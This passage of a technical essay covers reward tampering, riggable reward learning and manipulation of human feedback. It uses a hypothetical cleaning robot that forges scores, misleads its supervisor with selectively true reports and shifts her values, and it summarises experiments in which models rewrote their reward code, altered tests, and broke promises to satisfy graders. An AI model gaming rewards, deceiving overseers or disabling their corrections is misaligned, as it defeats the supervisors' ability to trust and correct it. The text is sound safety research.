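| Register (reward function) | The robot writes in a higher number | An independent count of the day's messes gives a lower total | A subtraction from the same register, because the robot can write the points back |
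| Camera (input) | The robot holds a photograph of a spill up to the lens, then takes it away | A second camera shows no spill | A penalty for a mismatch between register and log, if the log relies on the same camera |
| Log (feedback) | The robot adds entries for messes that never existed | A copy on another machine lacks those entries | A penalty for a mismatch between register and log, because they now agree |
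| Button and wire (feedback) | The robot works the wire loose while dusting | A test press leaves the register unchanged | Any penalty that travels along that wire |
| Reward model (feedback) | The robot deletes her harshest verdicts from the training data | The model's scores disagree with her new verdicts | Any penalty that the model itself calculates |

All the checks that would reveal tampering use evidence from somewhere other than the damaged part. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues explain why this is necessary in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but the reward for baking a cake could be false too, and it can't tell from the rewards alone which to trust.

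Their theorem states that if any true reward and any pattern of corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable true reward is at least half that of the worst strategy. Learning from the observed reward therefore can't do much about the problem, however clever the method. A supervisor who looked only at the register would be in the same position, because a reading of 100 could mean a forgery or an unusually messy day.

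The reward model has another weakness that deleted data doesn't explain. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski notes that a system trained on labelled examples of bridge-building might learn the intended meaning of the task, or that building a bridge means producing one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building. The second interpretation fits the labels at least as well, and people can't rule it out with another example because they would have to label the same case both ways.

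The robot's reward model could similarly learn to recognise either "days without tampering" or "days on which the supervisor found no tampering". The supervisor's verdicts always fit the second description, even when she is wrong, so a model that learned that description would give the highest reward to a day on which the robot deceived her. Only someone who knew more than she did about the days she misjudged could provide the labels needed to distinguish the two descriptions.

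*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the designer has to know what causes what to draw an accurate diagram, and that diagrams struggle to represent causal relationships that change over time. For instance, when the robot gained access to the supervisor's calendar, it gained a new way to affect her attention. A diagram drawn on the robot's first day at work would not have included an arrow for this.

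Still, drawing the variables is easier than listing the forbidden acts. Inviting a visitor, arranging a delivery and setting off an alarm all work by changing whether the supervisor pays attention, which is a single node in the diagram. A designer who has drawn that node can ask how to protect the supervisor's attention without guessing how the robot will interfere with it.

### What remains after the hardware is secure

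Suppose that engineers move the register to a sealed machine, add a second camera and use a log that accepts new entries but not changes. They also keep her past verdicts out of the robot's reach, put the button's wire in a steel pipe and test it every morning. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation and encryption to hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents. But even if all these measures worked perfectly, one path would remain:

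action → what the supervisor sees → what she believes → her verdict → register.

The engineers can't close this path, even though it can carry misleading evidence, because the supervisor needs it to find out what the robot did and judge it. If nothing the robot did could affect her verdict, she would punish honest days as often as dishonest ones, and the penalty would deter nothing.

The simplest way for an agent to exploit human feedback is to arrange what the supervisor sees. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the person watching to be holding the object. They class this as input tampering, with a human judging the agent instead of a reward program. The cleaning robot could similarly clean only the route that the supervisor takes and sweep everything else behind a door. A second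 inspector who took another route would notice, but a penalty for interfering with equipment would not apply, because the robot hasn't interfered with any.

The robot could also change what she believes about the things she sees. If it lies, someone can check its statements against the records, but it can also mislead her with true statements. Suppose the register sometimes jumps because of a software fault and sometimes because the robot has found a way to write to it after all. The robot reports every software fault promptly and accurately, and doesn't mention the other jumps. After twenty correct reports, she assumes the next jump is another fault.

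A penalty for false statements wouldn't apply here, because the robot's messages would all be true, and anyone who read them would see a series of useful bug reports. The supervisor's mistakes would be easier to detect. An engineer with a separate record of what caused each jump could ask her to explain a sample of the jumps and count how often she was wrong. There is no such test for a circuit, and none is needed, because a true message can't give a memory chip a false impression.

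Everitt and colleagues give other examples of influence through a person, nearly all of them hypothetical. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a more comfortable afterlife. Another inserts stories into the user's news feed about "great" ways to train a reward model. A third implants false memories of good deeds that it has not yet been rewarded for. In each case the user ends up with a false or at least unsupported belief, which better information might correct.

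In a different kind of example, which they mark as "possibly real", a social network that earns its reward from likes gradually wears down a user's judgement until the user enjoys whatever it offers. This changes the standard by which the user judges what is on the screen, though the user still sees it accurately.

In the office, the supervisor might see the floor as it is and know that the robot raises its own score, but she might no longer mind, perhaps because the robot has been pleasant for so long that punishing it seems petty. A designer could try to detect this change by telling her everything and asking for her verdict again. She would change her mind if the robot had staged the floor or misled her about the faults, but not if it had changed her values. Any penalty that depends on her present judgement would therefore miss this kind of influence, however well informed she was.

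The designer could compare the supervisor's verdict with one she gave on a similar case in her first week, or with the verdict of a colleague who has never met the robot. A difference would show that her standard had changed, but not that the robot had changed it or that the new standard was worse. After a year with the robot, she may know more about which irregularities matter. The designer has no specification to check the supervisor against, as an engineer would have for a suspect circuit.

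This also makes gradual influence harder to detect in a person. A circuit can drift slowly too, but comparing it with the original design reveals the total change. Suppose the supervisor at first punishes any unexplained gap between the register and the log, and the robot's influence raises the gap she tolerates by one point a week. After a year she accepts a gap of 52 points, worth more than five days of honest cleaning, although her standard never moved by more than a fraction of a point in a day.

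## Testing whether an agent can steer what it learns from people

So far, the supervisor's feedback has given the robot points or taken points away. Some designers instead have the agent treat what people tell it as information about what its goal should be, and then pursue that goal. Such an agent gains nothing from a favourable verdict itself. But if the supervisor's answer decides which goal it will pursue, the agent can gain by getting the answer that leads to an easy goal, as the grid-world agent did when it asked the fool instead of the expert.

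In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it, and so has a reason to care what people tell it. They propose two properties that a designer can check for, unriggability and uninfluenceability.

### From a history to a goal

In their framework, the agent takes n actions and observes something after each one. The full record is called a history:

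h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₙ oₙ

A candidate goal is a reward function R, which gives every complete history a score. A learning process takes a history and returns a probability for each candidate, written P(R | h). The agent knows how this process works and chooses its actions to maximise

Σₕ P(h) × Σ_R P(R | h) R(h),

which is the score it expects on whichever goal the process finally gives it.

This definition includes processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that announced the paper, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock, and the agent's goal depends on which side is up. If the agent doesn't look, it stays at 50–50. If it looks, it will become certain of its goal, but each goal is equally likely beforehand, so the expected probability of the "heads" goal is still one half. But an agent that can pick up the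 coin can turn it to heads, which makes that probability 1. If it then looks at the coin, it will correctly conclude that its goal is the "heads" goal.

The post also describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who tells the truth and one who lies. The AI could write "cake" or "death" on the ground and take that as the answer, which is no better than turning the coin over. It could also work out which guard is truthful and accept what he says once it is sure, but it can exploit this method too. Suppose "sure" means 99 per cent confident, and the AI is 98 per cent confident that the red guard is the truthful one. It expects him to say "cake", but death is much easier to provide. The AI can stop investigating so that it never has to accept his answer, or it can take control of him and make him say "death" before it finishes investigating.

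If the AI must immediately ask a randomly chosen guard, it can do neither of these things. It might ask the liar and get the wrong answer, but it can't choose which answer it gets. The two properties concern only this kind of control, so a process can have both and still give the agent a goal that nobody wanted.

### What steering is worth

Suppose an agent can produce 10 points of value for a person who wants goal A, or 2 points for a person who wants goal B. Working on the goal the person doesn't want produces no value. The person is equally likely to want either goal. If the agent doesn't get an answer, it treats the two goals as equally likely.

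| Plan | Agent's expected score | Value if the person wanted A | Value if the person wanted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do what the person says | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Steer the answer to A, then do A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Do A without asking | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Steering is worth 4 points more than asking by the agent's own measure, but it gives the person one point less on average, and a person who wanted B gets nothing.

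The agent will steer the person even when doing so takes effort. If talking the person into saying A takes 3 points' worth of effort, the agent still expects 7, which is more than the 6 it would get from asking. The outcome is worth 7 to a person who wanted A and −3 to a person who wanted B. Doing A without talking to the person would have been 3 points better in either case, because the answer the agent gets by steering contains no information. The agent rejects that plan because it would leave the goal uncertain.

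### The definitions

For any complete history h, let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the learning process gives each one. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the agent's history, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the agent does next and afterwards. The process in the example is riggable because asking leads to an expected reward function of ½R_A + ½R_B, while steering leads to R_A.

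A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles the goal, or at least the probability of each goal, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. In symbols, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to the goals in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Whether this process has either property depends on what the child believes beforehand:

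| The child's belief | The process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle case, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's goal then depends on which parent the child asks, so the facts about the parents don't determine it on their own. But the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer, so it can't aim for the easier career by choosing whom to ask.

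An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), compared these processes to treatments in medical trials. An unriggable process resembles a treatment whose average effect is zero, while an uninfluenceable process resembles one that has no effect on any patient. A drug that cures half the patients and harms the other half may have an average effect of zero.

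Unriggability can also disappear as the agent learns more. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a robot in the child's position finds one of the parents' diaries, which gives it some idea of what each parent will say, so it can choose whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would have changed the robot's expectations about both of them equally, and it would still have had no reason to prefer asking one over the other.

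New abilities can have the same effect. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can send only a fixed message asking for the password, it can't influence who knows the password, but if it can send any message, it does best by telling everyone the password and then letting them in. Designers therefore can't establish either property from the learning rule alone. They also need to know what the agent believes and can do, and to check again when its beliefs or abilities change.

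### What the theorems say

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the environment fixes the goal, the agent can decide how much evidence to collect but can't expect that evidence to favour one conclusion.

Conversely, for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function e(h) after every complete history. This second process may have to be defined over a larger set of environments, and the set of all deterministic environments is always sufficient.

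To see why, it helps to think of a deterministic environment as a table listing what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. There are usually far more tables than histories, so there is a lot of freedom in assigning goals to the tables. The proof starts with the average reward function before the agent has done anything. For each table, it then adds the change that each listed observation would make to it, including observations that follow actions the agent never takes. Because the process is unriggable, the changes from the actions not taken average out to zero, leaving the average reward function for the history that actually happened.

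This is a weaker reassurance than it may seem. In the child's case, the construction assigns the world in which both parents say "banker" the goal 1½R_banker − ½R_doctor, which nobody would recognise as either career. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. The theorem also applies to the chess player that swaps its goals. Because the two processes lead to the same best behaviour, the player would still lose on purpose under the uninfluenceable one.

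The other main theorem concerns agents that lower their own score on every candidate goal, like the one that gave up 3 points for an empty answer. A plan *sacrifices reward with certainty* relative to another if every history that could follow from it scores lower, on every candidate goal, than every history that could follow from the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses such a plan. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes such a sacrifice optimal. The relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

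The proof builds the relabelling. If a process is riggable, there must be some point at which two actions, call them *a* and *b*, lead to different expected goals. The new scores are as follows:

| Action | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 | Goal it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | −1 | Goal 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 0 | Goal 2 |

The agent chooses *a* because it would get 1 point from *a* and 0 points from *b*, even though *b* scores one point more than *a* on both goals.

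The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable process will cause such a loss with its actual goals. In the earlier example, steering was no worse for anyone than doing A without asking when it took no effort, and the loss appeared when it did take effort. A designer who finds that a process is riggable still has to work out what the agent would gain by steering and what people would lose.

### What the person would have said if asked at once

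Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can choose its goal by writing the note itself. If the designers instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write a note, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

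The general method starts with a fixed default policy, such as asking the person at once. For each possible environment, the designer considers what history the default would have produced and what goal the original process would have chosen from that history. That goal is a fact about the environment, so the agent can try to discover it but can't change it. The AI with the two guards would therefore try to learn what the truthful guard would have said if asked immediately.

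In the example with goals A and B, the agent now expects 5 points instead of 10 from steering the person, because there is still an even chance that the person would have said B. Asking at once yields 6 points, so the agent asks.

The researchers tested this in a small simulated grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its goal was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal was medicine. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent could visit either parent first. The repaired agent's default was to go straight to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct. They trained each kind of agent 1,000 times.

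| What the agent believed | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its own estimate | Its score on the correct goal | The repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

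A grid this small can confirm the algebra but can't show how a large trained model would behave. The low score in the last row also depends on counting the mother's answer as correct. The middle row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a supervisor's corrections, because the agent knew what its parents would say and did better, by its own measure, by not asking. A cleaning robot might avoid mentioning a shortcut that it expects its supervisor to forbid. It would not have tampered with equipment or misled her, so a penalty for either would not apply.

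For this repair to work, designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent also has to predict what would have happened under the default policy. It can learn to do this if people's feedback works the same way in the real and hypothetical cases, but the prediction may take a lot of computation.

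The agent may also ignore a correction that people actually make if they would not have made it under the default. Suppose the supervisor learns of a new kind of tampering only because she sees the robot do it. If the default was for the robot to stay in its charging dock, she would not have seen the tampering, so her objection would not affect the robot's goal, even though the penalty button is meant for such discoveries. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal in advance.

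The repair also leaves the agent with a reason to influence people in order to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn what the user wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots designed to do a mild form of this, planning their actions to drive people into situations where their behaviour reveals more about their goals. People might object to this even if the robot never tries to change what they want.

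Finally, the repair gives special weight to what people would have said at one moment, but their preferences may change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time and respond to what the AI does. It compares eight natural definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve such a person. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

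### A teacher drugged into smiling

A reader who commented on the announcement of Armstrong and colleagues' paper called its mathematical approach "most likely a dead end". The reader gave the example of an agent with only one candidate goal, to maximise how much its human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this goal a probability of 1 whatever the agent does or observes, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

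The example is correct and doesn't contradict the theorems. Uninfluenceability prevents an agent from choosing its goal by influencing people, but it doesn't prevent the goal from rewarding influence over them. The teacher's state of mind can be both evidence about what the agent should do and part of what the agent is trying to bring about. The two properties restrict only the agent's control over the evidence.

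The original penalty button has the same flaw. The robot's goal of a high number in the register is fixed, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable, but the robot can still gain by misleading the supervisor. Passing these tests therefore gives no evidence about whether a penalty is safe when the penalty is part of the score.

The commenter suggested adding constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment, so that a designer can ask whether the agent gains by altering the teacher's mind. Causal influence diagrams already allow this. The commenter still thought uninfluenceability might be worth having, but warned that if people could influence the agent's goal, the agent might need strange beliefs to satisfy the definition, such as that its own conversations with them make no difference.

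### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known design, seems to avoid both rigging and the smiling problem. A person and an AI share the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to infer it from what the person does. A smile earns the AI no reward unless the person's real goal includes it, and the AI would gain nothing by forging evidence about a goal it can't change.

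Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this claim under three assumptions: the data from the person doesn't directly affect the world, it carries information only about the intended reward, and that reward doesn't depend on the data. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to make it more informative. Some people concluded that the design would avoid wireheading.

Tom Everitt argued that it doesn't, because the agent can still misread the evidence. In their work on corrupted reward channels, he and his colleagues describe an agent that systematically misinterprets what its supervisor does in a certain state. It takes her action to mean that she wants to stay there, and concludes that the state is much better than it is. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera works in the office but fails in the storeroom, so that the robot sees the supervisor telling it to stay when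 she is beckoning it out. If nothing she does in the office shows how she compares the two rooms, the robot's best guess is that she wants it in the storeroom. It stays there and becomes more confident each time she beckons.

They also prove a general result about agents that treat observed reward only as evidence and try to maximise the true reward. Suppose the agent can see a state's reward only by being in that state. Suppose also that there are N states the designers can't guarantee are free of corruption, and that two or more of them may be corrupt. Even when the environment is easy to get around and has plenty of well-rewarded states, there are sets of possible environments in which the agent's worst-case loss approaches 1 − 1/N per step, out of a maximum of 1. With ten such states, that is 0.9. An agent that simply maximises observed reward does equally badly. The result requires that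 the agent have no other way of finding out which states are corrupt.

It is debatable whether the robot in the storeroom is wireheading. It estimates a high reward while doing little good, which is the outcome that worried Everitt. But it hasn't interfered with its camera, and under Armstrong's 2019 definition it is making a mistake rather than wireheading. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning removes one reason for the agent to corrupt the evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the agent notices corrupt evidence or leaves a place where errors make things look good.

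The supervisor may also be the source of the corruption. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how her behaviour relates to what she wants, and the designer has to specify this. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals. This assumption fails if the agent has misled or drugged the supervisor, and an agent that relies on it may treat her approval as evidence of what she wants.

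If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can use independent evidence to learn a state's true reward. It can do this by observing the state from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, since accurate observations will then outnumber corrupt ones. If one room is faulty, for example, observations from three rooms are enough. This works for a bad camera whose fault depends on where the robot is standing, but not for a supervisor with a false belief, because the belief will affect her feedback in every room.

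When several agents learn from several people, an agent may also gain by corrupting what another agent learns. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people who want different mixtures of two vaccines, each with an AI that has to infer its own person's preference. One AI poisons the other person to stop him from giving feedback, which changes the vaccine the other AI will make. Ward proposes having each agent assume that all people want similar things, so that it would rather observe the other person than silence him. Rohin Shah replied that this would help only until the agent had learned all it could about its own goal, because the other person's behaviour would then no longer be useful to it as evidence.

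Ward also proves that an observer can learn nothing about a person's goals from their behaviour if a manipulator can make people behave in any way and doesn't care which behaviour it gives to which person. In practice a manipulator would have less control, so the observer could still learn something. An observer who can't tell whether manipulation has taken place loses information even if it hasn't.

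## Judging whether a trained system will pursue its reward

The robot in the payoff model misleads its supervisor because it pursues points in the register. But training a system on reward doesn't obviously make it pursue reward, as Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If he is right, a trained robot might leave the register and the supervisor alone even when tampering would earn it more points, because it doesn't pursue points.

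Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather collect the reward for eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and get no reward. Turner strongly disagreed with the many people who expected very capable systems to be reward optimizers.

### What reward does during training

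His objection rests on how the training works. In the methods he had in mind, the agent tries an action *a* in a situation *s*, receives a reward R, and the training program then changes the agent's parameters by

step size × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability, and b is roughly the reward the agent usually gets. Training therefore makes an action more likely if it earns more than usual and less likely if it earns less.

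The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so the agent doesn't have to see it or know that it exists. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves ways of thinking into the network. A robot that earns a point for each spill it mops up might come to care about clean floors, about mopping, or about points, and its score so far would be the same in each case.

The formula also gives no weight to an action that the agent never tries. Suppose the robot chooses each day between cleaning, for 10 points, and forging the register, for 100, and nobody is watching. If a single adjustable number sets the probability p that it forges, the average push toward forging is p(1 − p) × 90. That is 22.5 when p is one half and about 0.09 when p is one in a thousand. When p is zero there is no push, although forging would still score 90 points more. The payoff model shows which action would score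 more, but what training reinforces also depends on which actions the agent tries.

Turner's original argument also relied on timing. People come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Similarly, if a robot already valued clean floors when it learned about the register, it would judge a plan to forge the register by its effect on the floors and would have no reason to carry it out.

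In 2023 Turner added a note limiting this objection to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the agent's habits without having it predict the results of its plans. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward pursues reward by construction. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern for the view that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

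Turner has also withdrawn his original timing argument, because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model already tends to think about what will score well, training can strengthen that tendency. He adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs want reward and may imitate it. By 2025 he considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022, but he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one spontaneously. His prediction would be wrong only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, had acquired this habit from standard reinforcement learning, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

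### Demski's reply

Turner told Demski that he thought both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading rested on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. He was confident that human feedback, used skilfully, could give an AI good values. If he is right, the supervisor with the penalty button might give the robot a lasting aversion to tampering by catching and punishing its first clumsy attempts.

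Demski agreed that it is false to explain the problem by saying that reinforcement learning agents try to seize their reward by definition. His concern is whether feedback can distinguish a robot that wants a clean office from an equally competent robot that models the process that awards points and does whatever that process will reward. If the supervisor judges the office on 100 days and gets three of them wrong, a robot that knows the true state of the office can predict 97 of her verdicts, while a robot that has learned how she judges can predict all 100. The second robot will therefore do at least as well as the first on any feedback she gives. Pressing the penalty button more often doesn't change this, because the second robot will predict those verdicts too.

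The bridge-building case in *Stable Pointers to Value II* has the same structure, and it arises even in an improved design. Demski supposes that the system models the physical world and that its classifier reads this model instead of the camera image. The system should then reject the television trick for the right reason, which is that no bridge exists. But the classifier might still have learned the unintended meaning mentioned earlier, which was whatever people labelled as bridge-building in the training examples. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 examples, the intended meaning fits 990 of the labels, while the unintended one fits all of them.

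To separate the two meanings, the developers need an example on which the meanings disagree, such as a situation that people labelled as bridge-building although it contains no bridge. They would have to add it to the data with the label "not a bridge", but then it would no longer be a situation that people labelled as bridge-building, and both meanings would give the same answer again. This happens with every negative example, because labelling it changes what the unintended meaning predicts. The supervisor has the same problem, because she would have to punish the robot for a day on which she didn't punish it.

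Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could ask about bridges in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. These are still bridges under the intended meaning, but not if "bridge" means whatever people label a bridge. He isn't sure how this should work in detail, and it requires the system to explain what it has learned in terms people can follow. He has also suggested giving feedback on how a system reasons, to offset the small advantage in accuracy it gains by modelling the feedback.

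His argument is about what feedback can rule out, so it doesn't show that training will produce a system that models its feedback. Many rules fit any set of data, and a network learns some much more easily than others. "Keep the floor clean" may be easier to learn than a detailed theory of one supervisor. Turner also rejects the idea that an agent holds rival theories about where its reward comes from and that training selects the most accurate one. He thinks training strengthens whatever influences inside the agent led to the rewarded action.

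Demski has restated his point in those terms. If an influence that models the feedback forms, the feedback won't weaken it unless it performs badly. The designer then has to prevent such influences from forming, or from having much effect on the system's behavior, with something other than more feedback of the same kind.

### Whether the order of lessons matters

Turner proposed that timing could be one such means. Suppose an agent learns to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. It already earns its usual reward by collecting diamonds, so R − b is close to zero and training changes little. If the agent later learns about reward, a tendency to seek reward directly may get almost no reinforcement.

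Demski disagreed, with low confidence. Some theoretical work on large networks suggests that training moves their parameters through a region where the effects of individual lessons roughly add up. If so, a lesson pushes the network in nearly the same direction whether it comes early or late. All the possible influences are then present from the start, so teaching the network about diamonds first gains little. He thought this was more plausible for language models than for reinforcement learning.

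Turner answered that this seemed to prove too much. If an agent that cares about diamonds learns about its training and then sets its own learning rate to zero, later training can't make it care about reward. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that order never matters, but it shouldn't reassure a supervisor, because the agent has disabled her means of correcting it. Demski accepted that designers might be able to fix certain things in place before a system can simulate its own training, but he had difficulty imagining powerful tools for doing this.

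Another difficulty with relying on early values is that an agent can seek reward as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes a system that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. An agent that values diamonds and understands that low scores lead to retraining has a reason to keep its scores high, and so to care what its supervisor sees. Even if early values settled what the agent ultimately wants, it could still gain by tampering with feedback.

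### Two experiments on tampering

Argument alone can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what networks learn. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran an early test of whether a language model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of tasks in which gaming earned reward. In the first task, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the last task, which they used only for testing, the model had access to the code that computed its reward.

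The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model that hadn't been through the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner gives a lower count, 8 in about 33,000, and takes the result as support for his view, since the model almost never used an exploit that was available to it. But the researchers had never rewarded the model for rewriting its reward, so the few cases show that a model that has learned other kinds of gaming can go on to tamper with its reward.

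The researchers retrained the model to stop gaming the earlier, milder tasks. This made reward tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it, and adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series didn't prevent it either. Punishing acts that a supervisor could see thus also reduced acts of another kind, a better result than Demski's argument would suggest. The experiment is two years old, though, and its model was far weaker than current ones.

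In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, described earlier, the exploit was much easier to find because the model only had to write down a high number. They begin with a theorem. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a wireheading action is always available and always yields 1, and no honest action yields more than r on average. An agent that maximises reward will then wirehead in every situation, because it would lose at least 1 − r in reward on average with each honest action, however much it cares about the future. If r is 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8.

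This describes an ideal reward maximiser, which Turner doubts that training produces. The models Africa and Ting trained inflated their grades anyway. The training used REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's note covers, for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task. A model that grades itself will sometimes give itself a high mark by chance or from overconfidence, and REINFORCE then makes high marks more likely, whether or not the model wants reward.

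The results also varied by task. On film reviews, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 when they set the reward and hardly at all when they didn't, so the link to reward accounts for nearly all the inflation on that task. Llama-3.1-8B mostly gave up on the tasks, but Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. A supervisor therefore can't infer from good work that a system hasn't tampered with its measurement. The two experiments differ too much for a comparison of their rates to mean much, but both fit the arithmetic of p(1 − p), in which training quickly reinforces an exploit that a model stumbles on very often, while one that takes several deliberate steps stays rare.

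### Whether current models seek reward

Neither experiment shows what the models were trying to achieve. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only a little, because a sentence like "To get a high reward, I should do this" might express a real aim, loosely mean "to do this well", or imitate how AIs talk in stories. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported for OpenAI that its o3 model and some newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as their training in general capabilities went on. The researchers call this "metagaming" and found it in games, capability tests and alignment tests. They don't regard it as harmful in itself, and successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same stretch of training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical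 reply, re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they support the researchers' interpretation.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research avoided having to interpret transcripts by changing what a model believes and watching what it does. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test program or a monitor.

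They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on it. The measure is the difference between the copies:

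rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the leadership favours it.

The documents needed to describe a conflict between the grader and users because, if they had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. The researchers kept the claim out of the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, and it gave the answer it thought the testers wanted.

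The team applied this to four snapshots of o3 from its capabilities training, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, the leadership, users and an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more deferential to everyone. The increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others.

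Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
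| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. A supervisor who had seen only the 9 per cent figure might have thought the late snapshot was fairly honest.

Training in reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. For one of the coding styles, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

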